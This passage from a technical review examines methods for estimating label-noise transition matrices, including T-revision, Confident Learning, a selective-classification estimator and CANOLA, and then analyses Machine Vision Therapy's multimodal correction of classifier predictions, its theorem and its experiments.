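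The experiments compared datasets with and without likely anchor points. For CIFAR-100, these were the 20% of images in each class that a model classified most confidently. The accuracies with 50% uniform noise were as follows.

| Method | All images | Likely anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward correction, first-draft matrix | 44.7% | 39.3% |
| Forward correction, revised matrix | 50.5% | 44.6% |
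| Reweighting, first-draft matrix | 44.0% | 39.3% |
| Reweighting, revised matrix | 50.2% | 44.8% |

Revision added 5 to 6 points in both columns, so it helps with or without anchors. But the revised methods lost as much as the others when the anchors were removed, so revision did not make up for their absence. Part of that loss may be unrelated to $T$, because removing the anchors also left a smaller and harder training set. Two of the three comparison methods that use no matrix lost about 5 points as well.

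On Clothing1M, T-revision raised the accuracy of reweighting from 70.95% to 74.18% and that of forward correction from 71.79% to 72.25%. The initial transition matrix came from the 50,000 clean labels, so these results do not show that T-revision works without them.

### Counting confident disagreements

*Confident Learning* (2019) uses a count over many images instead of a reading from a single one. It starts with predictions for each image from a model that did not train on that image. Each class's threshold is the average probability the model gives that class on images recorded as belonging to it. An image counts as a likely husky if its husky probability reaches the husky threshold. If an image reaches several thresholds, the method chooses the most probable of those classes.

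For example, if the husky threshold is 0.70 and an image labelled "wolf" has a husky probability of 0.75, the image counts as a husky mislabelled "wolf". The method then rescales the counts to match how often each label occurs in the dataset. If 20 of every 100 likely huskies carry the label "wolf", the estimate for the husky-to-wolf entry of $T$ is 0.2.

The thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others, and the method relies more on how the model ranks images than on its exact probabilities. The paper proves that the counts are exact, apart from rounding, under the strong condition that the predictions sort every image into its true class. If a model confidently mistakes huskies in snow for wolves, the method counts the annotators' correct labels as errors.

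### An estimator with a guarantee

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, also count labels in groups of images, but they can bound the error. For each class, they train a selector that accepts some images and rejects the rest. To estimate the husky row, the selector looks for a group in which as many images as possible carry the label "husky", subject to a minimum group size. The shares of "husky", "wolf" and "fox" labels in the accepted group then form the row. The counting uses a separate part of the data from the training.

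With $K$ classes, the following bound on the error in row $j$ holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The paper swaps the rows and columns of $T$; the formula here follows the definition above.)

$$\max_k |T_{jk} - \hat{T}_{jk}| \le C_j\,(R_j + \varepsilon_j) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m_j}}, \qquad C_j = \frac{2}{T_{jj} - \max_{l \ne j} T_{lj}}$$

- $R_j$ is the smallest possible share of other true classes in a group of the required size. It is close to zero if the class has enough unmistakable images.
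- $\varepsilon_j$ measures how far the trained selector falls short of the best one.
- $m_j$ is the number of accepted images used for counting.
- $C_j$ is large when another class receives the label $j$ almost as often as class $j$ does.

For huskies in the example, $C_j$ is 2/(0.8 − 0.3) = 4. If the selector finds the best possible group, this group contains 1% other animals, and 2,000 accepted images are available for counting, then every estimated entry in the row is within about 0.10 of its true value with 95% probability. A stricter selector lowers $R_j$ but leaves fewer images to count.

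An average over a group is much easier to estimate than the single-image probabilities that anchor points rely on. In the worst case, the error of a single-image estimate shrinks very slowly with more data when images have many features. With 100 features and a moderately smooth relation between features and labels, a hundredfold increase in data may reduce this error by only about 4%. The same increase makes the counting term in the bound ten times smaller.

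de Juan and colleagues tested two versions. One ranks images by a classifier's score and chooses a cut-off, while the other trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for rejecting an image. The table gives the average absolute error per entry of $T$. Letter and Satellite are sets of numerical measurements, with 26 and 6 classes.

| Dataset and noise | Anchor points | Cut-off version | Penalty version |
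|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| MNIST, 20% uniform | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Letter, 20% uniform | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Satellite, 20% uniform | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% to one class | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| MNIST, 45% to one class | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Letter, 45% to one class | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Satellite, 45% to one class | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

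The experiments use a neural network for MNIST, random forests for Letter and Satellite, and features from a pre-trained vision model for CIFAR-10. With uniform noise, both new versions beat the anchor method throughout, though narrowly on Satellite. When 45% of each class is given a single wrong label, the results are mixed, and the anchor method does best on Satellite. The bound predicts that this setting is harder, since $C_j$ is 20, compared with about 2.6 for ten classes with 20% uniform noise.

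A matrix can have a small average error per entry and still have large errors overall, because most entries are close to zero. For Letter with 20% uniform noise, assuming no label errors would give an average error of about 0.015, a third of the anchor method's. On CIFAR-10 with 45% noise, the penalty version's average error of 0.015 per entry adds up to 0.15 over a row of ten.

All the noise was artificial and class-conditional, so it satisfied the method's main assumption. The tests also measured errors in $T$, not the accuracy of classifiers trained with it. The number of selectors grows with the number of classes, so a dataset like ImageNet would require a lot of computation. The penalty version trained 520 classifiers for just the 26 letters. Rare classes are also difficult because they have few images to accept.

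### CANOLA: from a matrix to corrected labels

Loss correction leaves the wrong labels in the dataset. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced CANOLA, which uses $T$ to train a model and then uses the model's predictions to change the labels.

CANOLA trains two networks, one on all the images and the other on a growing subset that looks clean. At first, an image joins the subset if the first network predicts its recorded label. Later, both networks must predict it. CANOLA then estimates the transition matrix $T$ from the second network's probabilities. If that network assigns an image a probability of 0.9 for husky and 0.1 for wolf, the image adds 0.9 to the husky count and 0.1 to the wolf count for its recorded label.

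Next, the second network trains on all the images with a version of forward correction. Once its loss has settled, CANOLA blends its predictions $p$ with the current labels:

$$\text{new label} = \alpha\,p + (1-\alpha)\,\text{old label}$$

Suppose an image has the label "wolf", the network gives husky a probability of 0.9 and wolf 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After one round, the label is 45% husky and 55% wolf. If the prediction stays the same, the next round makes the label 67.5% husky, so husky becomes the most likely class. CANOLA re-estimates $T$ each round, and most of the benefit came within about ten rounds.

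Nguyen and colleagues tested CANOLA mainly on labels produced by models. One set came from the multimodal language model Qwen2-VL-7B, which labelled images directly, a second from a classifier trained on a few clean labels, and a third from a method that spreads labels between similar images. These labels were for images of clothing (FashionMNIST), organs in medical scans (OrganAMNIST) and aerial scenes (RESISC45). The tests also included 32,100 Clothing1M images with sellers' labels. The last two columns give the macro F1 (the average of the per-class F1 values) of a small network trained on the labels and tested on clean ones.

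| Dataset and source of labels | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, language model | 30.1% | 21.8% | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| FashionMNIST, classifier | 12.0% | 10.7% | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| FashionMNIST, label spreading | 14.6% | 10.6% | 81.1 | 88.6 |
| OrganAMNIST, language model | 76.2% | 66.9% | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| OrganAMNIST, classifier | 17.9% | 14.8% | 86.8 | 82.7 |
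| OrganAMNIST, label spreading | 27.6% | 21.5% | 80.4 | 75.1 |
| RESISC45, language model | 35.9% | 21.2% | 62.5 | 77.2 |
| RESISC45, classifier | 14.7% | 9.2% | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| RESISC45, label spreading | 11.6% | 8.7% | 90.5 | 92.1 |
| Clothing1M, sellers | 38.3% | 28.5% | 61.0 | 65.7 |

CANOLA reduced the share of wrong labels every time, but on OrganAMNIST the trained network twice got worse by 4 to 5 points. Docta, a method that corrects labels by comparing them with those of similar images, also left 14.8% of the classifier's OrganAMNIST labels wrong, yet the network trained on its labels scored 87.1. Evidently, something besides the number of remaining errors affects how well the network performs. One possible explanation is that CANOLA's remaining errors follow a pattern that a network can learn, whereas more scattered errors partly cancel out.

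Among the tested training methods that tolerate noise without changing any labels, DivideMix did best on Clothing1M, scoring 65.0, almost the same as CANOLA. On the language model's RESISC45 labels, CANOLA led by 77.2 to 71.3, but on the classifier's more accurate labels, DivideMix led by 92.6 to 91.7. Repairing labels seems most worthwhile when many of them are wrong.

How much the matrix contributes is hard to tell, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test a version that left out only $T$. On the language model's RESISC45 labels, relabelling with the network from the first stage left 32.6% of the labels wrong, against 21.2% for the full method, which adds the matrix, gradual blending and repeated rounds together. Replacing labels outright instead of blending them left 28.7% wrong, so blending explains a good part of the gain.

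### When the errors depend on the image

All these methods use the same matrix for every image. Suppose two thirds of husky photographs are clear and annotators label 5% of them "wolf", while the other third show huskies in deep snow and annotators label half of those "wolf". The average is 20%, as in the example, but that rate is wrong for both kinds of photograph.

Forward correction with this matrix would misclassify the snowy huskies, which are labelled "husky" half the time. It trains the network to output the true-class probabilities that would produce this rate under $T$. If $h$ is the probability of a husky and the only alternative is a wolf, then $0.8h + 0.3(1-h) = 0.5$, so $h = 0.4$. The network therefore gives a husky in snow a 0.6 probability of being a wolf, even though $T$ is exactly right on average.

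A separate matrix for each image would describe noise that depends on the image, but these matrices cannot be identified from noisy labels alone. If each matrix can be chosen freely, any true class probabilities can produce any recorded label probabilities. A workable method has to restrict how the matrix varies, for example by assuming that similar images share one.

How well a single transition matrix describes label noise depends on the source of the errors. Patrini and colleagues defend a single matrix for closely related classes, such as dog breeds, which non-experts may be unable to tell apart in any photograph. De Juan and colleagues point to earlier work in which single-matrix methods were effective even when the noise might vary between images. However, the human errors in CIFAR-10N depend on the image as well as the class.

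### Annotator errors and classifier errors

A table of the same form can describe a classifier's mistakes if the predicted class replaces the recorded one. Each entry is then the probability that the classifier predicts class $j$ for an image of class $i$. The arithmetic is the same, but the two matrices have different uses and go out of date for different reasons.

A matrix of annotator errors describes how one dataset got its labels, so it stays valid for those labels whatever images the trained classifier is later used on. A matrix of classifier errors is specific to one classifier and one source of images. Suppose a classifier mistakes 10% of huskies for wolves and 10% of wolves for huskies in clear photographs. With equal numbers of each, a "wolf" prediction is wrong 10% of the time. If fog raises the first error rate to 50% and leaves the second unchanged, the share of "wolf" predictions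 that are wrong rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. A correction based on the clear photographs would greatly underestimate this share.

The changes can be large. When the classes are equally common, accuracy is the average of this matrix's diagonal entries, and heavy Gaussian noise reduced that average by more than half for CLIP ViT-L/14. Each new shift therefore calls for a new estimate. The same applies to relabelling models. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-VL-7B mislabelled 30% of the clothing images but 76% of the organ scans.

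Classifier errors also violate the class-conditional assumption. Two annotators may disagree about the same photograph, but a finished classifier normally gives it the same prediction every time. Whether that prediction is wrong depends on the image, while the matrix records only how often errors occur in each class. Neither kind of matrix helps with OOD detection, because every row belongs to a known class. A photograph of a bear, for example, has no row if bear is not one of the known classes.

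Directly estimating the matrix of classifier errors requires knowing the true classes of some images from the new source. The cost of labelling these images limits the estimate's precision, and Machine Vision Therapy uses only three per class.

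## Machine Vision Therapy: correcting a classifier's predictions with a multimodal model

In Machine Vision Therapy, Huang and colleagues use three labelled images per class to estimate which classes a classifier confuses on shifted images, and to show a multimodal language model what those classes look like. The multimodal model then checks the classifier's doubtful predictions, and the classifier trains on the corrected predictions. The method assumes that every image belongs to a known class, so its main aim is out-of-distribution generalisation.

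Machine Vision Therapy treats a classifier's errors under distribution shift as label noise. A classifier that predicts "husky" for a drawing of a wolf resembles an annotator who confuses the two animals. A transition matrix can narrow the possible true classes from 1,000 to a handful. This helps because multimodal models answer in free text, and a reply such as "a wild dog" may match no name on the class list. Huang and colleagues therefore ask the model only whether one particular class is right.

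The steps are easiest to follow with one image. Suppose the classifier sees a drawing of a wolf and gives husky a probability of 0.70 and wolf 0.10. (All the numbers for this drawing are invented.)

### Step 1: finding the likely confusions

The classifier first predicts a class for every unlabelled image. Huang and colleagues sort the images in each predicted class by confidence (the classifier's highest class probability) and pick three at equal intervals. If the classifier predicts "husky" for 90 drawings, they take the 30th, 60th and 90th, and a person records what each one shows. The most confident predictions are mostly correct, so picking only those could miss wolves that the classifier mistakes for huskies.

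The images have to be sorted by predicted class because their true classes aren't known yet. But the later steps need labelled examples of each true class, and three drawings classified as "husky" might not include a husky. In the experiments, the set of labelled images, which the paper calls the support set, contains three images per category. This set is easy to build from a benchmark that already has labels, but harder to build from new images.

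For 1,000 classes, the support set requires 3,000 labels, which is a lot compared with the 5,000 images in each ImageNet test. In an early version of the paper, Huang and colleagues called the fine-tuning "completely unsupervised" because these labels do not directly train any weights. In the published abstract, they call it "nearly unsupervised", which is more accurate because the labels help determine the corrections that the classifier trains on.

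Huang and colleagues define the transition matrix $T$ by

$$P(Y \mid X) = T^\top P(\tilde{Y} \mid X)$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the predicted class and $Y$ the true one. Here $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the true class is $j$ when the classifier predicts $i$, the reverse of the usual convention. The likely true classes for a "husky" prediction are then the largest entries in the husky row. Huang and colleagues look up the candidates by indexing $T$ with the predicted class, and the example here reads this as taking the row, in line with the formula.

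The method needs six candidate classes for each prediction, but three labels can identify at most three. If the three "husky" drawings turn out to show two huskies and a wolf, the row contains 2/3 for husky, 1/3 for wolf and zero for the other 998 classes. The other four candidates must come from the classes tied at zero, and Huang and colleagues do not explain how they break the tie.

Simple counts from three labels would miss a confusion that affects 20% of "husky" predictions about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). One solution would be to use the classifier's probabilities for every class on every labelled image. If the classifier gives a labelled malamute a probability of 0.6 for malamute and 0.3 for husky, the image would add 0.3 to the malamute entry in the husky row. All 3,000 labelled images could then contribute to each row, and few entries would tie, though the ranking would still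 be rough.

The classifier's six most probable classes for each image could be used as candidates without extra work. Huang and colleagues prefer the matrix because an unusual style or background can distort the probabilities for a particular image, so its true class may not be among the top six. The matrix records confusions typical of each class, but this means that every image classified as "husky" gets the same candidates, even if one drawing looks like a fox and another like a polar bear.

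The anchor-point estimator, which needs no clean labels, cannot replace the support set. A trained classifier always gives the same image the same prediction, so a second network trained on those predictions would learn to reproduce them, and the resulting matrix would show almost no errors.

### Step 2: diagnosis

The multimodal model now checks whether "husky" is right for the drawing of the wolf. Its prompt contains three pictures, each with the statement that the image shows a photo of a husky and the question "True or False?" The first picture is a labelled husky, with the answer "True". The second is a labelled wolf, with the answer "False", chosen because wolf is the class most likely to be confused with husky. The third is the drawing, for which the model supplies the answer.

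In-context learning means giving a model worked examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The negative example should come from a class easily confused with the predicted one. A picture of a truck would also make the statement false, but it would not help the model tell a husky from a wolf. The examples here are drawings too, because the support set comes from the shifted images.

For each class, Huang and colleagues choose the labelled images whose classifier scores are most similar to those of the image being checked. They ask the multimodal model each question three times, with examples chosen this way, and average the results. Softmax converts the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" into probabilities. For example, scores of 1 for "True" and 2 for "False" give "True" a probability of 0.27.

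The detection score averages this probability, $g_0$, with the classifier's confidence:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(g_0 + \max_c f_c(x)\right)$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. If $\Delta$ is above 0.6, the method accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it goes on to test the other candidates.

| Drawing with the prediction "husky" | Classifier's confidence | Probability of "True" | $\Delta$ | Next step |
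|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wolf in the example | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.485 | Test other candidates |
| A typical husky | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Accept |
| A wolf that the classifier is sure is a husky | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | Accept |
| A husky that the classifier is unsure about | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 | Test other candidates |

The third row shows a mistake. The multimodal model gives "True" the same low probability as in the first row, but the classifier's high confidence outweighs it. The result in the fourth row only adds time, because husky remains a candidate and can still be chosen. When the classifier's confidence is 0.20 or lower, $\Delta$ cannot exceed 0.6, whatever the multimodal model's output.

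Huang and colleagues combine the two numbers because the classifier is usually confident when it is right, while the multimodal model is better at giving wrong predictions a low score. They also use $\Delta$ for OOD detection, where a low value marks an image as belonging to an unknown class. In the correction procedure, a low value leads to a search among known classes, so a picture of an animal outside the class list would still receive one of the listed names.

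### Step 3: therapy

For the drawing of the wolf, the multimodal model next checks the other five candidates one at a time. The prompt for "wolf" contains a labelled wolf and a labelled husky, each with the statement that the image shows a wolf. The answer given is "True" for the wolf and "False" for the husky. The drawing follows with the same statement, and the model answers whether it is true. The negative example always comes from the class that the classifier originally predicted.

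| Candidate | Positive example | Negative example | Probability of "True" for the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (original prediction) | Husky | Wolf | 0.27 |
| Wolf | Wolf | Husky | 0.81 |
| Malamute | Malamute | Husky | 0.42 |
| Coyote | Coyote | Husky | 0.38 |
| Samoyed | Samoyed | Husky | 0.10 |
| Arctic fox | Arctic fox | Husky | 0.06 |

Wolf has the highest probability, so it becomes the drawing's new label. The original prediction would have stayed if husky had scored highest.

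The formulas in the paper use the raw score for "True" in both the detection score and this final choice. Using the probability makes more sense, since the text converts the scores with softmax and $\Delta$ averages the result with another probability. The two can rank candidates differently. If "True" and "False" both score 5 for one candidate, the probability of "True" is 0.50. If they score 4 and 2 for another, it is 0.88, even though the raw score for "True" is lower.

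With three rounds per question, testing the six candidates takes 18 prompts. An accepted prediction takes only three, and testing all 1,000 classes would take 3,000 prompts.

The correction must fail if the true class is not on the shortlist. The method has no option for "none of these", so it picks a label even if every candidate scores below 0.3. The six probabilities also come from separate questions and need not add up to one. Comparing them assumes that the multimodal model has the same tendency to answer "True" for every class. If it is more likely to answer "True" for "wolf" than for "malamute", perhaps because wolves are more common in its training data, the method will relabel some malamutes as wolves.

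### Step 4: fine-tuning the classifier

The classifier now trains on the new labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For the drawing, this lowers the husky score and raises the wolf score, whereas training on the classifier's original prediction would have reinforced the mistake.

Huang and colleagues fine-tune CLIP's image network for three epochs (passes through the data) and keep the multimodal model frozen. For CLIP ViT-L/14 they use a very small learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which limits how far a single wrong correction can move the weights. They fine-tune only on images that went through the therapy step and test on a separate set.

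Leaving out the accepted predictions keeps confident errors, like the one in the table of detection scores, out of the training set, so the classifier isn't trained to repeat them or to correct them. It also leaves a training set of mainly difficult images, without the easy, correctly classified ones that might help the classifier keep what it already knows.

Huang and colleagues give three reasons not to use the multimodal model instead of the classifier for every new image. The multimodal model has to answer several questions per image and cannot process large batches, so they estimate that it could be about 1,000 times slower. It also needs a lot of GPU memory, and one built on a language model with 13 billion weights may need several GPUs. Finally, the companies that run some of these models can withdraw them, so access may be temporary.

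Fine-tuning limits this extra computation to the correction stage, after which the classifier runs at its original speed. This saves the most computation if the classifier will process many more images of the same kind. The correction stage would have to be repeated for each new kind of shift, because each kind needs its own matrix.

### The theorem

The published abstract of Huang and colleagues describes the method as "guaranteed to find the ground truth" under mild assumptions. The guarantee builds on a theorem from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They propose that a language model treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about a hidden "concept", which here would be the task of judging whether a statement matches a picture. The model's answer is an average over all possible concepts, weighted by how probable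 each one is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\, d(\text{concept})$$

Each example shifts the weights towards concepts that fit it. Suppose the model initially assigns a rival concept ten times the probability of the right one, and each example doubles the right concept's odds. The right concept then has a probability of 29% after two examples and 99% after ten. Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples $n$ grows without limit, the weights of the wrong concepts shrink to zero and the model's answer becomes the best possible one.

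Huang and colleagues extend this to their "True or False" prompts. With $S_n$ for the examples, $x$ for the image, $y$ for the class in the statement, $z$ for the answer and $\phi^*$ for the right concept, their result as $n \to \infty$ is

$$\arg\max_y\, p(z \mid S_n, x, y, \phi^*) \to \arg\max_y\, p_{\text{prompt}}(z \mid x, y)$$

When $z$ is "True", this means that the class with the highest probability of "True" is the one that really matches the image. The main assumptions are as follows:

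- The pre-training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. Each concept corresponds to one such process.
- The right concept is among those that generated the pre-training data.
- Each example provides enough evidence to separate the right concept from every other. The condition is $\sum_j KL_j(\phi^*\|\phi) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ for every wrong concept $\phi$. The left side measures how differently the two concepts predict the tokens of an example, and the right side measures the disruption caused by joining unrelated examples together.
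- Images and class names go together in the prompt exactly as they did in pre-training.

The last assumption is strong because it requires the multimodal model to have already learned the right pairing of images and class names, including for the shifted images. If it has, examples can help the model apply what it learned about drawings of wolves, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the right answer if it learned nothing about them.

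The proof also has a gap. It never uses the fact that the answer is "True", so the same steps would show that the true class also has the highest probability of "False". When the two probabilities add up to one, both results can hold only if every class ties. The error seems to arise where the proof treats $p(x, y)$ as a constant, although it varies with the class $y$.

### Why one pair of examples may not be enough

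Even a sound proof would guarantee nothing for a single pair of examples, because the theorem concerns an unlimited number of examples and each prompt in Machine Vision Therapy contains two. Asking three times does not give the model six examples together, because each prompt still contains only one pair. Two examples also fit many rules. The first answer is always "True" and the second always "False", so a model that alternated the two would fit both examples and then answer "True" for every image.

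Xie and colleagues found such limits in experiments with small models trained on artificial data that largely matched the theory. Changing the order of the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, a few examples did worse than none, perhaps because the prompt's unfamiliar format interfered with the model's predictions, and accuracy recovered only as they added more. With 64 examples, a four-layer transformer was 60.2% accurate and a 16-layer one 84.7%, although a perfect predictor would have scored 100%. In-context learning failed for concepts absent from the training data.

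Larger language models may not follow the Bayesian account. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple synthetic data. If a Bayesian model generates extra data points and adds them to its prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. The tested models' predictions drifted in some settings, and their uncertainty did not shrink as it should have with more data. The drift appeared more in long generated sequences than in short ones, so it is only indirect evidence about prompts with two examples.

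*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) studied seven models on three image-captioning benchmarks and found that they relied mainly on the text of the in-context examples and made little use of the images. This would be a serious weakness in Machine Vision Therapy, where the positive and negative examples contain the same statement and differ only in the picture and the answer. A model that ignored the pictures could learn the answer format from the examples, but not how a husky differs from a wolf.

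Models can also copy answers from the examples or follow the majority answer, as Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mimicking or Reasoning*. In the same experiments, adding examples often made performance worse. Using one "True" example and one "False" example at least leaves no majority to follow.

Newer and larger models make better use of example pictures. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images that contradict patterns in their training data, such as a peacock with three legs. Without examples, a model may answer that the peacock has two legs. Sixteen examples with balanced answers raised accuracy on such images by 27.2 points for a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion weights and by 15.1 points for one with 32 billion. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

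The versions with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less. Small models also performed about the same when Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples, which suggests that these models barely used the examples' content. The main multimodal model in the 2024 experiments, MMICL, is built on a language model with about 11 billion weights, closer in size to the models that benefited least. Size is only a rough guide across different designs, but a current model would probably learn more from the same husky and wolf. However, Wang and colleagues found that examples helped little when a model lacked the underlying visual skill, so a labelled pair is unlikely to help a multimodal model that cannot see the difference between the two animals in a drawing.

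## What Machine Vision Therapy's experiments show

Huang and colleagues tested Machine Vision Therapy mainly on CLIP ViT-L/14, with MMICL as the multimodal model. The table compares the original classifier, the corrected labels, and the classifier after fine-tuning on those labels. All the images belong to known classes.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Corrected labels | CLIP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
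| ImageNet-V (unusual viewpoints) | 51.8% | 62.1% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 69.3% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.6% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.4% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.2% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation | 75.8% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.4% | 53.0% | 79.2% |
| DomainBed (average of 17 tests) | 80.6% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
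| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 13.4% | 25.0% | Not fine-tuned |

Fine-tuning raised this classifier's accuracy on every dataset tested, but by very different amounts. The gain was 17.0 points on ImageNet-V, about three times the next largest (5.8 on ImageNet-A), but only 2.0 on Sketch and 0.3 on V2. On the validation photographs, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, a net gain of 55 correctly classified images in a sample of 5,000. This is probably not chance, since accuracy on the full validation set rose by a similar amount, from 75.5% to 77.1%.

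The simplest alternative, fine-tuning CLIP on only the three labelled images per class, reached 53.6% accuracy on ImageNet-V and 81.6% on DomainBed. The labelled images alone therefore account for little of the gain on ImageNet-V and about a third of the gain on DomainBed.

However, this baseline may not make full use of the labels. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) counts 85 classes among the objects in ImageNet-V, which would make 255 labelled images. If CLIP trained on these for three epochs in batches of 16, as in the main method, it would take only 48 very small training steps.

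### New styles and damaged images

DomainBed is a collection of benchmarks, each with images of the same classes in several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Huang and colleagues used four of them. For each test they left out one domain, fine-tuned CLIP on the others, and measured its accuracy on the omitted domain. This is harder than the ImageNet tests because the classifier has to recognise the classes in a style absent from its fine-tuning images.

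More than half of the total gain came from one benchmark, VLCS, where average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 86.1%. Accuracy on PACS was already 98.0%, which left almost no room for improvement, and it rose to 98.5%. Accuracy rose from 87.9% to 91.9% on OfficeHome and from 62.6% to 64.6% on DomainNet.

On ImageNet-C, fine-tuning raised CLIP's average accuracy over the 15 kinds of corruption from 56.9% to 60.1%. The gain was 2.2 points at the mildest level and 4.0 at the most severe. Even so, the fine-tuned classifier loses almost 26 points between those two levels, compared with nearly 28 for the original. Accuracy improved most on images with altered contrast, from 58.4% to 63.8%, and least on images with JPEG compression, from 61.4% to 62.9%.

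The average accuracy of the corrected labels also fell as the damage increased, from 69.8% at the mildest level to 43.6% at the most severe. This is a less favourable result than the four randomly chosen images that Huang and colleagues use to illustrate MMICL's robustness, on which its answers stayed consistent at every level. Oh and colleagues found that multimodal models generally do worse as a shift grows, so corrections are likely to be least reliable under the largest shifts, where the classifier most needs them.

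For two other benchmarks, the results give only the accuracy of the corrected labels. On Spawrious, whose images have misleading backgrounds, correction raised average accuracy from 94.5% to 95.2%. On CelebA, the face dataset, it raised average accuracy on 12 yes-or-no attributes from 52.5% to 60.6%. The CelebA baseline is weak, though. CLIP was right about moustaches only 29.0% of the time, so reversing its answers would have given 71.0% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for the corrected labels.

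### Better classifiers from worse labels

Most surprisingly, CLIP improved after training on labels from Otter, a weaker multimodal model, even though those labels were often less accurate than CLIP's own predictions.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Labels corrected by Otter | CLIP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 69.3% | 64.1% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.6% | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% | 70.1% | 81.8% |
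| MNIST | 76.4% | 52.0% | 81.3% |
| DomainBed average | 80.6% | 77.0% | 82.0% |

The labels that CLIP trained on were probably worse than these averages suggest. Accepting a prediction leaves the label unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from the images sent to therapy, which are the only ones CLIP trains on. For example, if half of the MNIST images went to therapy, Otter's labels for them would be about 49 points less accurate than CLIP's predictions. This assumes that the reported label accuracy includes the accepted predictions, as the algorithm implies, and that the fine-tuning images resemble the test images.

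The method therefore can't work only because it fixes more labels than it breaks. One possible reason is that Otter's errors are more scattered than CLIP's. Suppose CLIP labels 60 of 100 similar drawings of wolves "wolf" and the other 40 "husky", while Otter labels 55 "wolf" and spreads the other 45 evenly over five classes. Otter is less accurate, but its "wolf" labels are about six times as common as any one wrong label, compared with 1.5 times for CLIP. A network that learns the most common label for similar pictures would get a clearer signal from Otter's labels.

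Alternatively, Otter's corrections may have contributed little, and CLIP may have benefited from further training on pictures like those in the test. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### What the matrix and the examples contribute

Huang and colleagues compared their estimated transition matrix for ImageNet-V with the true one. The distance between the two (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 3.83 when they picked images at equal steps of confidence and 4.46 when they picked images at random. A matrix that assumed no errors would be at least 4.4 away, if the true matrix covers the 85 classes and its diagonal averages 51.8%, CLIP's accuracy. The estimate seems to capture some of the real confusions between classes, but only roughly.

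In a more practical comparison, Machine Vision Therapy used the classifier's six most probable classes as candidates instead of the six from the matrix. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting labels.

| Test set | Classifier's top six | Candidates from the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet-V | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.7% | 70.7% |
| ImageNet validation | 74.2% | 75.1% |
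| ImageNet-R | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 58.4% | 59.0% |

The matrix did better on all six sets. It added 5.2 points on ImageNet-A, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the main results give 71.2% for what appears to be the same method on the same set, an unexplained difference of 5.7 points. In this comparison, labels from both kinds of candidates were also less accurate than CLIP's original predictions.

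The matrix may improve the labels partly in a way its designers did not intend, by comparing correct predictions with fewer similar classes. Three labels per class are too few to determine all six candidates, so some are arbitrary. An arbitrary candidate such as "teapot" is easy to reject for a drawing of a wolf, whereas the classifier's top six classes are likely to include several other canines. Kisel and colleagues found a similar effect in multiple-choice tests of multimodal models, where accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower with easily confused wrong options than with random ones. Replacing the five alternatives with random classes would test this explanation.

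Huang and colleagues also varied the number of candidate classes from 2 to 12 and found that about six worked best. A shorter list leaves out the true class more often, while a longer one gives the multimodal model more wrong classes to choose from.

Machine Vision Therapy varied the examples in the prompt and found that MMICL depended little on them. With the usual pair, one true and one false, its labels on ImageNet-V were 62.1% accurate. Two true examples gave 60.9% and two false ones 61.2%. Reversing the answers, so that a real husky had the answer "False" and another animal "True", lowered accuracy only to 58.3%, still 6.5 points above CLIP's predictions. A model that had learned the task from the examples would have got most of its judgements backwards, so MMICL must have relied mostly on what it already knew.

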